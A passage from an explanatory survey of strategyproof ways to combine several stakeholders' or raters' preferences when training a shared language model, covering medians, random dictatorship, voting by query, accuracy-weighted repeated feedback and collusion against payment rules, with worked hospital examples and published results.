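| Liu, Wang and colleagues | A valuation, which a trained language model applies to sample replies | Text access, with many test replies before each period | Strategyproof and individually rational up to an unknown error |
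| Yun and colleagues | A value for clicks | The model's internal activations | Strategyproof and individually rational if brands' neurons don't interfere |

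## Strategyproof rules that use no money

Charging for influence doesn't suit every group that shares a model. A provider can instead remove the gain from misreporting by making less use of what the parties report.

Suppose five hospitals must agree on how much detail their assistant gives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to its ideal. If the provider takes the mean, the result is 0.52, and the last hospital can raise it to 0.54 by reporting 1 instead of 0.9. If the provider takes the median, the result is 0.5, and reporting 1 changes nothing. The last hospital can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move the result further from its ideal.

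Hervé Moulin published the classical analysis of such rules in 1980. The median is strategyproof whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each party has one ideal point and likes the result less the further it is from that point in either direction. The median stays strategyproof if the designer adds fixed ballots before taking it. Adding two ballots at 0.3, for example, lowers the hospitals' result from 0.5 to 0.4. A provider could use fixed ballots to keep the result near the reference model's setting, much as the KL penalty does in the shared objective.

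### More than one scale

Taking a separate median for each feature of a model can produce an impossible result. Suppose three departments share a model that can give three replies, and each department has a different favorite that it wants the model to give every time. For each reply, the departments' ideal probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. The median is 0 for all three replies, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1.

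The same difficulty arises when people vote on how to divide a budget, because the shares have to add up to one. Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan solved it in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2021) by adding extra ballots with adjustable values. In one version for three voters, each item gets four extra ballots at 0, $t$, $2t$ and $3t$, each capped at 1. The rule raises $t$ from zero until the items' medians add up to one. In the departments' case, the median for each reply is $t$, so the rule stops at one third and gives all three replies equal probability.

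Under this rule, each party does best by reporting honestly if it cares only about the total absolute difference between the result and its own ideal. The children's hospital does not fit this assumption well. It wants plain replies but would much rather have a mixed reply than a detailed one, whereas the total difference is the same whether a plain reply is replaced with a mixed one or a detailed one.

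### Why some welfare has to be lost

Without payments, a strategyproof rule generally can't choose the model that maximizes the parties' total score. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method of training on feedback from $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total in the worst case.

Suppose ten raters each have a favourite reply that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. A compromise reply is worth 0.99 to everyone, so its total value is 9.9, while each favourite has a total value of about 1.

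The proof turns a training method into a voting rule and applies Gibbard's 1970s theorem about voting rules that use chance. If voters may rank the options in any order, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules in which one voter's ballot decides the outcome and rules in which only two options, fixed in advance, can win. If one rater's ballot decides and the rule picks that rater's favourite, the total is about 1. A rule with two fixed options will rarely include the compromise, because the designer must choose the pair before knowing which of many possible replies everyone will find acceptable. The expected total is therefore about a tenth of what the compromise would give.

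A rule could instead pick one rater at random and choose with equal probability between that rater's top two replies, which would select the compromise half the time here. The bound still holds, because in the worst case the rater can rank the compromise below a long list of replies that no other rater likes.

Random dictatorship picks one party at random and follows its preference. If each of the $k$ parties is equally likely to be picked and scores can't be negative, the expected total score is at least $1/k$ of the highest total any reply could get. Each party has a $1/k$ chance of getting its favourite reply, so the expected total is at least $1/k$ of the sum of everyone's highest scores, and no reply's total can exceed that sum.

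The bound allows a rule to guarantee half the best total for two departments, but only 0.1% for a thousand raters. Groups whose members broadly agree will do far better than either figure.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians for raters who compare pairs of replies. As in their analysis of manipulation, a rater's score for a reply is a weighted sum of its features. The method has five steps:

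1. Each rater compares $n$ pairs of replies, and the developer keeps every rater's answers separate.
2. For each rater, the developer finds the weights that make that rater's answers most likely. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
3. The developer draws a confidence region around each estimate, which very probably contains the weights behind the rater's answers. More comparisons make the region smaller.
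4. To score a candidate model, the developer considers every way of picking one set of weights from each region, takes the median weight for each feature, and calculates the model's score from those medians. The lowest of these scores counts.
5. The developer chooses the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

The method is pessimistic because it uses the lowest score. This steers the developer away from a model that looks good only because the raters compared few replies like its own.

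The median blocks the single-rater attack described earlier, in which one of eleven raters pretended to care about bullet points. The other ten give bullet points a weight of zero, so the median weight is zero whatever the eleventh reports.

The proof that stakeholders do best by reporting honestly depends on a strong assumption about the available models. Each model has an average value for every feature, and across all the models these averages must fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. The developer can then raise or lower any feature without affecting the others, so the best model has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one.

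Only the signs of the medians matter in that case, so with an odd number of raters and exactly known weights, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change the result, and reversing its sign can only move the result for that feature away from what the rater prefers.

Without the box, a rater can gain by lying about a weight. Suppose the model has to choose between reply A, with features (0.5, 0.5), and reply B, with features (0.75, 0). This invented example has three raters:

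| | Weight on the first feature | Weight on the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With these medians, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.525, so A wins. But rater 1 would get 0.75 from B and only 0.70 from A. If rater 1 reports a weight of 0 on the second feature, the median for that feature falls to 0 and B wins. Lying helps rater 1 because the model can get more of the first feature only by giving up some of the second. Brevity and completeness conflict in the same way, so few sets of real features are likely to form a box.

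Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the bound on what a rater can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. The bound is larger if a rater's comparisons don't cover the full range of models that training could produce, because other raters' lies could push training towards any of those models.

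Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the chosen model's average score can fall short of the best. Part of the shortfall comes from using medians instead of means, and this part shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/k}$ as the developer adds raters. The rest comes from estimation error, whose bound grows as $k\sqrt{d/n}$. A developer who doubles the number of raters therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each rater to keep the bound on estimation error the same.

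Adding raters brings the median close to the mean only if the two are equal in the population the raters come from. Suppose 60% of people slightly dislike bullet points, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% like them a lot, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The method will remove bullet points however many of these people the developer recruits.

Under the method's assumptions, its output approaches the best model as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. This doesn't contradict the $1/k$ bound, because the worst case for that bound violates those assumptions. In that case, each rater wants a different reply, and a model can't give several replies at once, so the possible averages don't form the box that the method assumes.

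Raters may still exaggerate under this method, but they do no harm if they keep the right signs. A larger weight makes an estimation error less likely to flip the sign of a median, so the bound on lost welfare is the same whether raters report honestly or exaggerate in this way.

### Describing a model by its impact

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid the need for a box of features. They study a model that answers queries, each of which is a choice between two options. Each party's score is again a weighted sum of features. They summarise the whole model by its impact vector:

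$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(q_z-\tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\right].$$

Here $q_z$ is the probability that the model picks the first option in query $z$, and $\alpha_z$ is the first option's features minus the second's. The average is over the queries the model will face in use. The impact vector $\psi$ measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than tossing a coin for every query would. A party with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n\cdot\psi$ relative to the coin toss.

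Suppose that the hospitals' assistant faces two equally common queries, and that the features are plainness and detail about side effects. In one query, the first reply has 2 more units of plainness and 1 fewer unit of detail, so $\alpha$ is $(2,\ -1)$. In the other, the first reply has 1 more unit of detail, so $\alpha$ is $(0,\ 1)$. If the model picks the first reply 80% of the time in the former case and 60% in the latter, its impact is

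$$\tfrac12\bigl[0.3\,(2,\ -1)+0.1\,(0,\ 1)\bigr]=(0.3,\ -0.1).$$

If the children's hospital has weights of $(1,\ 0.5)$, it gets a benefit of 0.25. If the cancer centre has weights of $(0.2,\ 1)$, it gets −0.04, slightly worse than a coin toss.

A party's benefit is a weighted sum of the impact vector's entries, though it depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each point inside it corresponds to one setting of the model's parameters, ignoring parameter changes that don't affect any query. A designer can therefore choose an impact first and then find a model that produces it.

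This replaces the box of features with a box of queries. A designer can pick any list of probabilities, one for each query, and work out its impact. A single model can then achieve that impact, or come as close to it as the designer likes, even if the features conflict.

### Menus and votes

As in the classical setting, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each party its favourite item from a menu that the party's own report can't change.

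For example, if four of the five hospitals choosing a level of detail report 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the fifth can move the median anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. That range is its menu. If it prefers 0.9 and reports so honestly, the median is 0.5, the value on its menu closest to 0.9. Under the mean, its menu runs from 0.34 to 0.54, but an honest report yields only 0.52, even though 0.54 is closer to 0.9.

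Although checking whether a rule meets this condition is easy, listing all the rules that do is hard, because the same outcome has to be the best item on every party's menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe finding a complete list as a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options. They focus on a family of rules in which the parties vote on each query.

For each query, the provider reduces each party's report to a vote for one of the two replies, then combines the votes using a rule it fixed in advance. A vote records only which reply a party prefers, so the party cannot exaggerate how strongly it prefers it. Under the rule, an extra vote for a reply must never make that reply less likely, and a reply that every party votes for must be chosen. Each party does best by reporting honestly, because its vote on a query affects only that query and voting for the reply it likes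 less can never help.

Majority voting is one example. Another is to give each reply a probability equal to its share of the votes. If seven of ten hospitals prefer the plain reply to some question, the model gives it 70% of the time. This has the same average effect as random dictatorship, since a hospital drawn at random would pick the plain reply 70% of the time.

When voters can have any preferences, random dictatorship is essentially the only strategyproof lottery that respects unanimous wishes. Voting by query allows more strategyproof rules because it assumes every party's score is a weighted sum of known features.

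The simplest way to run a random dictatorship is to train a separate model for each party and draw one at random for every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can replace this lottery. The impact of the random dictatorship is the weighted average of the parties' ideal impacts. One setting of the parameters produces this average exactly if it lies inside the polytope, and some setting comes arbitrarily close if it lies on the surface. The single model gives every party the same average benefit as the lottery, though its probabilities on any particular query may differ.

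When a chatbot writes free-form text, a provider using separate models should choose one party at random for the whole reply to avoid the mix-ups seen in the token auction.

The provider can give parties unequal weights in the vote, but the weights can't depend on what the parties report. If the weights are based on staff numbers, the provider has to check those numbers itself, because there is no charge to deter parties from inflating them. Schemes that adjust a rater's weight according to past accuracy need a separate argument that raters do best by reporting honestly.

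### The cost on real preferences

Random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible welfare in this setting. For any fixed lottery weights, Wojtowicz and colleagues construct preferences under which it achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum total welfare, unless that total counts only one party. In their construction, one party has a very strong preference and a majority has a weak preference for the opposite outcome.

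They also measured the loss on four datasets of real human choices. They estimated each participant's feature weights from their answers, and compared a random dictatorship, in which every participant was equally likely to be the dictator, with the model that maximizes total benefit. In the table, the majority's lead is the average gap between the shares of participants on the two sides of a query.

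| Data | What people chose between | Majority's average lead | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two replies from a language model | 60 points | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of a food donation | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of people or animals in a traffic accident | 41 points | 41.8% |

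Community Alignment is the dataset closest to the case of a shared chatbot. Its participants came from five countries, and the analysis used the 2,387 who had made at least 20 choices. The food data come from 19 participants in the Pittsburgh project described earlier.

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. The food and kidney participants mostly agreed on which features were good but disagreed about how much each mattered. In the food data, that disagreement was enough to split the vote on many queries, because a choice often sets one good feature against another, such as a short drive against a poorer neighbourhood.

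These losses are far from the worst case, but a provider could reasonably object to giving up a quarter of the achievable benefit. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to random dictatorship, because the participants had no stake in the result and so no reason to lie. If they had a stake, a provider that tried to maximize their total benefit would be working from false reports and would probably fall short of the maximum too.

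Each of these two methods left some Community Alignment participants worse off than a coin toss would have. Random dictatorship produced the least variation in benefits between participants, at least when people's choices closely followed their estimated preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested floors, rules that maximize total benefit while guaranteeing every participant a minimum. Floors protected the worst-off participants but lowered the average benefit, and a small number of participants accounted for most of that reduction. A floor can't replace a strategyproof rule, because when everyone is already above the minimum, the provider is maximizing a sum of reported scores, and parties can gain by exaggerating.

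All of these results depend on the chosen features. The researchers reduced the Community Alignment replies to 15 features, and a party that cares about something outside them cannot vote on it. Letting scores depend on the squares of features clearly improved predictions of choices only for kidneys, and using simple weighted sums there lowered welfare by about 1%.

### Whether raters can manipulate ordinary training

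Kleine Buening and colleagues find that raters can manipulate existing methods of training on feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the most common method, which pools everyone's comparisons and fits one model to them, becomes strategyproof as raters become perfectly consistent. Both results hold because they make different assumptions about what raters can express and how the developer uses it.

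The proof of strategyproofness compares pooled training to a lottery. If the queries in training are the same as those in use, the trained model has the same effect as drawing a rater at random for each query and following that rater's choice. If every rater always picks the reply they prefer, this lottery is a form of voting by query, and nobody can gain by lying.

Real raters are less consistent. In the kidney data, participants changed their answers on 6.9% of the comparisons that repeated an earlier question. The usual statistical model assumes that people waver more when their preference is weak, so how often a rater makes the same choice indicates how strong the preference is. A rater can therefore exaggerate a preference by answering more consistently.

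For example, suppose two raters answer many comparisons between a plain reply and a detailed one. Answering honestly, one picks the plain reply 70% of the time and the other 10%. Pooled training produces a model that gives the plain reply 40% of the time. If the first rater instead picks it every time, the model gives it 55% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under this statistical model, a rater always gains by acting more certain. Once both raters answer with complete certainty, they can't exaggerate any further, and their answers are simply votes.

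If raters are honest and fairly consistent, the trained model is already close to a random dictatorship. The gap shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive, but the guarantee is weak if they find even one query hard to decide.

Consistency isn't enough if the queries in training differ from those in use. In another invented example, four raters judge plain against technical wording in one set of comparisons, and replies with and without a closing disclaimer in another. Two prefer plain wording, and one prefers a disclaimer. In use, the model always chooses between a plain reply with a disclaimer and a technical reply without one. If the effects of the two features add, the trained model picks the plain reply 25% of the time.

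Suppose one of the raters who like plain wording puts a weight of 1 on plain wording and −0.5 on disclaimers. This rater would rather have the plain reply, even with its disclaimer, and can raise its probability to 50% by voting for disclaimers in training. The lie doesn't hurt the rater because the model never has to choose between replies that differ only in whether they have a disclaimer. If it did, the rater would start seeing unwanted disclaimers.

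The setting that Kleine Buening and colleagues study allows both kinds of manipulation. The developer estimates the strength of each rater's preferences and uses the estimates to choose among models that may behave quite differently from the replies in the comparisons. The developer also picks the model with the highest score, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues' result requires a model that keeps the probabilities it learned. For example, a model that learned to give a reply 55% of the time must keep giving it at that rate, not every time.

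Developers can't match the training queries exactly to those in use, because users keep asking new questions. The Borda count that An and Du find in ordinary reward modelling has a similar weakness. A rater can lower a rival reply's score by ranking it below poor replies that the model would never give. Developers therefore shouldn't treat ordinary feedback training as strategyproof, but they can make it harder to manipulate by collecting comparisons that closely resemble real use.

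### What is lost when strength doesn't count

Medians, votes and lotteries are strategyproof largely because they don't use the strength of a party's preferences. This is a serious drawback when a few parties have much more at stake than the rest.

Suppose ten hospitals share an assistant and have to decide whether its replies about a common painkiller should include a warning about cancer drugs. The warning is worth 10 to one of them, a cancer centre. A shorter reply without it is worth 1 to each of the other nine. The total value is therefore 10 with the warning and 9 without it.

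| Rule | How often the warning appears | Expected total | Compared with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the total, with honest reports | 100% | 10 | +0.5 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 9.5 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 10% | 9.1 | −0.4 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 9 | −0.5 |

Random dictatorship achieves 91% of the best total but is worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues count only gains over a coin toss, which can be negative, while the $1/k$ bound counts scores from zero. This is why the rule's worst case can be much worse in their analysis than the bound suggests. A provider reading a claim about lost welfare should check which baseline the claim uses.

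With an externality payment, the cancer centre could pay 9, the amount the other hospitals lose, to get its warning and still be 1 better off. Giving each party an equal budget of artificial currency would also let parties show what matters most to them.

If the provider knows in advance where the stakes are high, it can take them into account without payments. In voting by query, it can use different weights for different queries, as long as it fixes the weights before the parties report. It could give the cancer centre more than half the votes on questions about drugs that interact with cancer treatment, and an equal vote on everything else. The centre would get its warning and still gain nothing by lying about its preferences, but every hospital would have an incentive to lobby the provider over the weights.

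## Weighting raters by their record in repeated feedback

Most of the rules so far collect each party's preferences once. Many developers instead collect feedback repeatedly, perhaps every week, and retrain the model each time. Repetition gives raters more chances to manipulate the result, but it also gives the developer a record of each rater's accuracy. If a rater's future influence depends on that record, the developer can penalize false reports by reducing that influence, without using payments.

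Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a training rule based on this idea. Each round has five steps:

1. The developer shows all the raters the same prompts, each with two candidate replies.
2. For each pair, every rater reports a probability that users will prefer the first reply.
3. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it.
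4. The developer releases the model and observes which reply users preferred in each pair.
5. The developer reduces each rater's weight according to the size of its errors.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. With $m$ pairs in a round, the new weight is

$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\left(1-\alpha\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat p_{ij}-o_j)^2\right),$$

where $\hat p_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s report on pair $j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if users preferred the first reply and 0 if they preferred the second. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly errors reduce a rater's weight. Weights never rise, but an accurate rater still gains influence over the average because the others lose weight faster.

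### Why honest reports keep the most weight

Suppose a rater believes that users will prefer the first reply with probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its squared error will be 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3, so its expected squared error is 0.21. The table compares other reports, with $\alpha=0.1$ and a current weight of 1.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected new weight |
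|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.975 |
| 0.7, the truth | 0.21 | 0.979 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.970 |

A rater with belief $b$ who reports $r$ expects an error of $(r-b)^2+b(1-b)$. The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when the report is honest.

This result depends on squaring the errors. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) showed that when forecasters want as much weight as possible, the same update is truthful with squared errors but not with absolute errors. With absolute errors, the rater in the example would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, so it would always claim to be certain.

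Because the updates multiply, a cut to a rater's weight now lowers its weight by the same proportion in every later round. Hao and Duan conclude that honesty maximizes a rater's expected total weight over all rounds. This holds only if the outcome of one round reveals nothing about how well the rater will do later. Suppose the rater in the example expects each unit of its current weight to bring twice as much later weight if users prefer the first reply as it would if they prefer the second. Keeping its weight then matters more when users prefer the first reply, so its best report is 0.82 instead of 0.7.

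### Regret

To measure how well a rule learns whom to trust, Hao and Duan use regret, the system's total error minus that of the best single rater:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T L_t-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_{i,t}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the mean squared error of the weighted average in round $t$, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the error rater $i$ would make by reporting its true beliefs. The developer can identify the best rater only in hindsight. The average extra error per round stays constant if regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, but shrinks towards zero if regret grows like $\sqrt T$.

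Suppose one of five raters always knows what users will prefer, and the other four always report 0.5. When users prefer the first reply, the plain average is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16, and the median is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Neither method uses the raters' records, so these errors never shrink, and the regret after $T$ rounds is $0.16T$ for the average and $0.25T$ for the median.

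Under the weighted rule with $\alpha=0.12$, the four uninformed raters lose 3% of their weight each round and the expert loses none. After 100 rounds, the expert has 84% of the total weight and the system's error has fallen to 0.006.

The proof that regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$ tracks the total weight of all the raters. This total shrinks quickly when the system makes large errors, but it can never fall below the best rater's own weight, which shrinks slowly. The system's error therefore can't stay far above the best rater's. With $N$ raters, this gives

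$$R(T)\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\alpha}+\frac{9\alpha T}{8}.$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the system slow to learn, while a large one makes it overreact to a few bad rounds. The bound is smallest at $\alpha=\tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, where it is about $2.1\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

That guarantee is weak for a developer who retrains once a week. With five raters and 100 rounds, or almost two years, the bound allows an average extra error of 0.27 per round, while a system that always reported 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25. The example shows that the rule can do much better than its bound, but this isn't guaranteed.

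Plain averaging also does better than its worst case when raters make independent mistakes. Suppose each of five raters has separate evidence that is right 70% of the time, and reports 0.7 for the reply it favours. Each rater's expected error is 0.21, but their average's is 0.18. Weighting by accuracy helps most when some raters are much better than others.

Hao and Duan (2024) also call the median untruthful, although it is strategyproof in the one-shot setting, where raters want the result to be close to their ideal. Here they instead want the system to choose their own report. If everyone else reports the same number, a rater can have their report chosen only by repeating that number, whatever they believe.

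### Simulations with synthetic raters

Hao and Duan simulated the rule on a task of summarising Reddit posts, but they generated both the raters' and the users' preferences at random. Regret depends only on the reports and the outcomes, so the posts had no effect on the measured regret.

In a run with five raters, 100 rounds and 50 prompts per round, the more accurate raters ended with more weight. With 100 raters, the average regret per round fell towards zero under the weighted rule but not under the average or median rules. These results fit the theorems, but the experiments did not test whether human raters would lie.

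### The extension to crowdsourcing

The same two researchers extended the rule in May 2026, in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. The raters are now phone users, and the questions are factual, such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm. The platform can check the answers later against data from sensors in the road.

Sensors sometimes fail, so some recorded answers are wrong. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are wrong, a rater does best by predicting the record instead of the truth. With a 10% error rate, a rater who believes an answer has probability 0.7 should report 0.66. The paper proves that this shift is never larger than $\varepsilon$ and that the errors add at most $2\varepsilon$ to the average regret per round.

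It also shows that two common alternatives reward lying. Hedge multiplies each rater's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the rater's error. With $\eta=0.1$, a rater who believes 0.7 does best by exaggerating slightly and reporting about 0.709. Expectation-maximization (EM) works without observed answers by inferring the likely answers from the raters' reports, and it gives more weight to raters who match them. A rater who believes the answer is no but expects the others to say yes therefore gains by saying yes too.

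The paper proves that a more accurate newcomer will overtake an established rater in expected weight, even if the newcomer starts with less. For example, with $\alpha=0.12$ and an average error 0.15 lower, a newcomer with a tenth of the established rater's weight catches up within 128 rounds. But the platform can't start newcomers at a weight of 1. Existing raters' weights have been falling since the first round, so an inaccurate rater could regain its influence by opening a new account.

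In a test on real radio data, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to say whether a wireless channel was busy. Over 20 rounds, the weighted rule had the highest win rate of the methods compared. The win rate was the share of test questions that the tuned model got right and the original got wrong, so it ignored questions that only the original got right. The reports came from radio measurements, so the test is better evidence that weighting sources by accuracy filters out poor ones than that it makes people honest.

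### When only one rater answers

Asking everyone in every round may cost too much. In the crowdsourcing paper's second rule, the platform asks only one rater per round, chosen with probability proportional to the rater's weight, $(1-\beta)\gamma_i+\beta$. The accuracy score $\gamma_i$ starts at 1 and falls when the rater makes an error. The constant $\beta$ sets a minimum weight, so every rater has some chance of selection. The platform divides each reduction in the score by the rater's chance of selection, so that being asked more often doesn't in itself make a rater lose weight faster.

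The crowdsourcing paper claims that this rule is truthful and keeps regret at order $\sqrt T$. That would improve on the earlier truthful rule in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020), whose regret bound for this setting is of order $T^{2/3}$. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), no choice of parameters gives the earlier rule a better worst-case rate than $T^{2/3}$.

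However, the new formula can't achieve $\sqrt T$ regret if even the best rater keeps making errors. Every rater's accuracy score then shrinks towards zero while the floor stays fixed. Once the scores are far below the floor, all the weights are nearly equal and the platform chooses raters almost at random.

Suppose the best of five raters has an average error of 0.1, the others have 0.25, and the platform runs 250,000 rounds with the recommended settings. By the end, the best rater's score is about 0.00002, far below the floor of about 0.004, so its chance of selection is back to roughly 20%. This problem didn't appear in the published simulation because it ran for only 2,500 rounds and its best rater was almost perfect, with an average error of about 0.003. That rater's chance of selection rose to nearly 80%. Freeman and colleagues avoid the problem by converting the scores into shares of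 the total before adding the floor.

### Raters who want a larger share

Hao and Duan assume that raters want a high weight, but a rater's influence on the average depends on their share of the total weight. If everyone's weight doubled, nobody would have more influence. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that forecasters care about their share, and show that the weight update Hao and Duan later used is not truthful for such forecasters.

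To adapt their example, suppose two raters are certain that users will prefer the second reply, and a third thinks either reply is equally likely. All three have a weight of 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If users prefer the first reply, the two confident raters drop to 0.9 each, so whatever weight the third rater keeps is a larger share of the total. The third rater therefore has more reason to protect its weight in that case, and its best report is a probability of about 0.508 for the first reply, instead of 0.5. This raises its expected share by only about two millionths.

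When $\alpha$ is small, the rule is very nearly truthful for raters who care about their share in the next round. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a similar result for a rule closely related to Hedge, under which forecasters have no reason to misreport by more than order $1/\sqrt T$.

A developer can remove even this incentive by comparing each rater with the average. In Freeman and colleagues' rule, rater $i$'s share $s_i$ changes to

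$$s_i^{t+1}=s_i^t\Bigl[1-\alpha\Bigl(\ell_{i,t}-\sum_j s_j^t\,\ell_{j,t}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The shares always add up to 1, so the developer never has to divide by a total that depends on the outcome. A rater's new share falls linearly as its own squared error rises, so the rater maximizes its expected share by reporting honestly, which minimizes its expected squared error. The regret bound is $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, slightly better than Hao and Duan's. There seems to be little reason to prefer their version when every rater answers.

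Freeman and colleagues tested their rule on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by the news site FiveThirtyEight. In the 2018–19 season, 302 people predicted all 267 games. The rule performed almost identically to the standard multiplicative update. Both used the same forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have changed their forecasts under each rule.

The proof covers raters who care only about their share in the next round. Raters who look further ahead can sometimes gain by lying, though only by a negligible amount in Freeman and colleagues' examples. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removes this incentive with lotteries. For each past round, the system draws one rater at random and gives that rater a penalty point with a probability between 1/2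 and 3/4, depending on the rater's error in that round. The system then follows the rater with the fewest points and redraws all the points before the next choice.

A report can affect only the rater's own chance of a penalty in one lottery, so a rater maximizes its chance of selection in every future round by reporting honestly. Like Hao and Duan's argument, the proof assumes that raters treat the rounds as unrelated. Learning is slower, because regret grows with $\sqrt N$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of raters. For 100 raters, those factors are 10 and about 2.1. Freeman and colleagues expected their simpler rule to be a better choice in practice than an earlier lottery of this kind, even with forward-looking raters.

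A developer can undo all of this by rewarding only the top rater, such as with a bonus or a permanent job. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who believe that an event will happen with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 0.9 raises that to 80%, because the first forecaster then wins if the event happens. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and chosen his own to maximize his chance of a prize.

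Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy only if chance plays a part in choosing the winner. They propose awarding the prize by lottery, with better odds for more accurate forecasters.

### Raters who want to change the model

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about what the final model does, and that weighting raters by accuracy doesn't address this. Suppose the rater who believes 0.7 has a fifth of the total weight and wants the model to give the first kind of reply. Reporting 1 instead of 0.7 moves the average by 0.06 towards that reply. With $\alpha=0.1$, the false report lowers the rater's expected weight from 0.979 to 0.970, or by about 0.9%.

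If a rater told this lie in every round, its expected weight would take about 75 rounds to fall to half of what it would have been with honest reports. With weekly rounds, the rater would have extra influence for almost a year and a half. Lying in the last round does not reduce the rater's influence, because the developer never uses the weights updated after that round.

Raters may also have motives outside the system. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because the public dislikes unexpected rain. With $\alpha=0.1$, this exaggeration would reduce a forecaster's expected weight by only 0.4% each time, which the forecaster might well accept to keep an audience happy.

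The rule also needs an observed right answer. There is one for whether a road was congested, and for which reply users preferred if the developer shows them both. But there is none when parties disagree about what the model ought to say. In that case, the rule rewards raters for predicting users' choices, and users may side with one party most of the time.

Suppose patients who use the hospitals' shared assistant prefer plain replies 70% of the time. The cancer centre wants detailed replies, so its rater always reports 0 and has an expected error of 0.7. A second rater predicts the patients' choices by reporting 0.7 and has an expected error of 0.21. After 50 rounds with $\alpha=0.1$, the second rater's expected weight is 13 times the first's. The centre has lost nearly all its influence for stating its preference openly, though it never made a factual mistake.

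Each hospital could still use accuracy weights among its own raters, by asking them to predict what its patients prefer and weighting them by how accurate their past predictions were. The hospitals would then need another rule, such as a vote or a payment, to combine their results.

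## When payment rules stop working

The proof behind externality payments shows that a hospital can't gain by misreporting if it acts alone, registers and reports only once, values the result in money, and can afford the payment. Real parties can break each of these conditions.

### Collusion

Suppose a provider has to choose between two finished models, A and B. One group values B at 10, two others value A at 3 each, and no group gets any value from the other model. If all three report honestly, B wins by 10 to 6. The group that wanted B pays 6, which is what the other two lose in total.

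Now suppose the two smaller groups agree to report 11 each, so that A wins by 22 to 10. The provider calculates each group's charge by removing that group's report. With one group's report removed, A still wins by 11 to 10 because of the other group's false report, so neither group seems to have changed the outcome and neither pays. Each gains 3, the provider's revenue falls from 6 to 0, and the chosen model is worth 6 to the parties instead of 10.

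Neither group could do this alone. If only one reports 11, A wins by 14 to 10, and the liar pays 7 for something worth 3 to it. But once its partner has reported 11, a group loses nothing by keeping the agreement.

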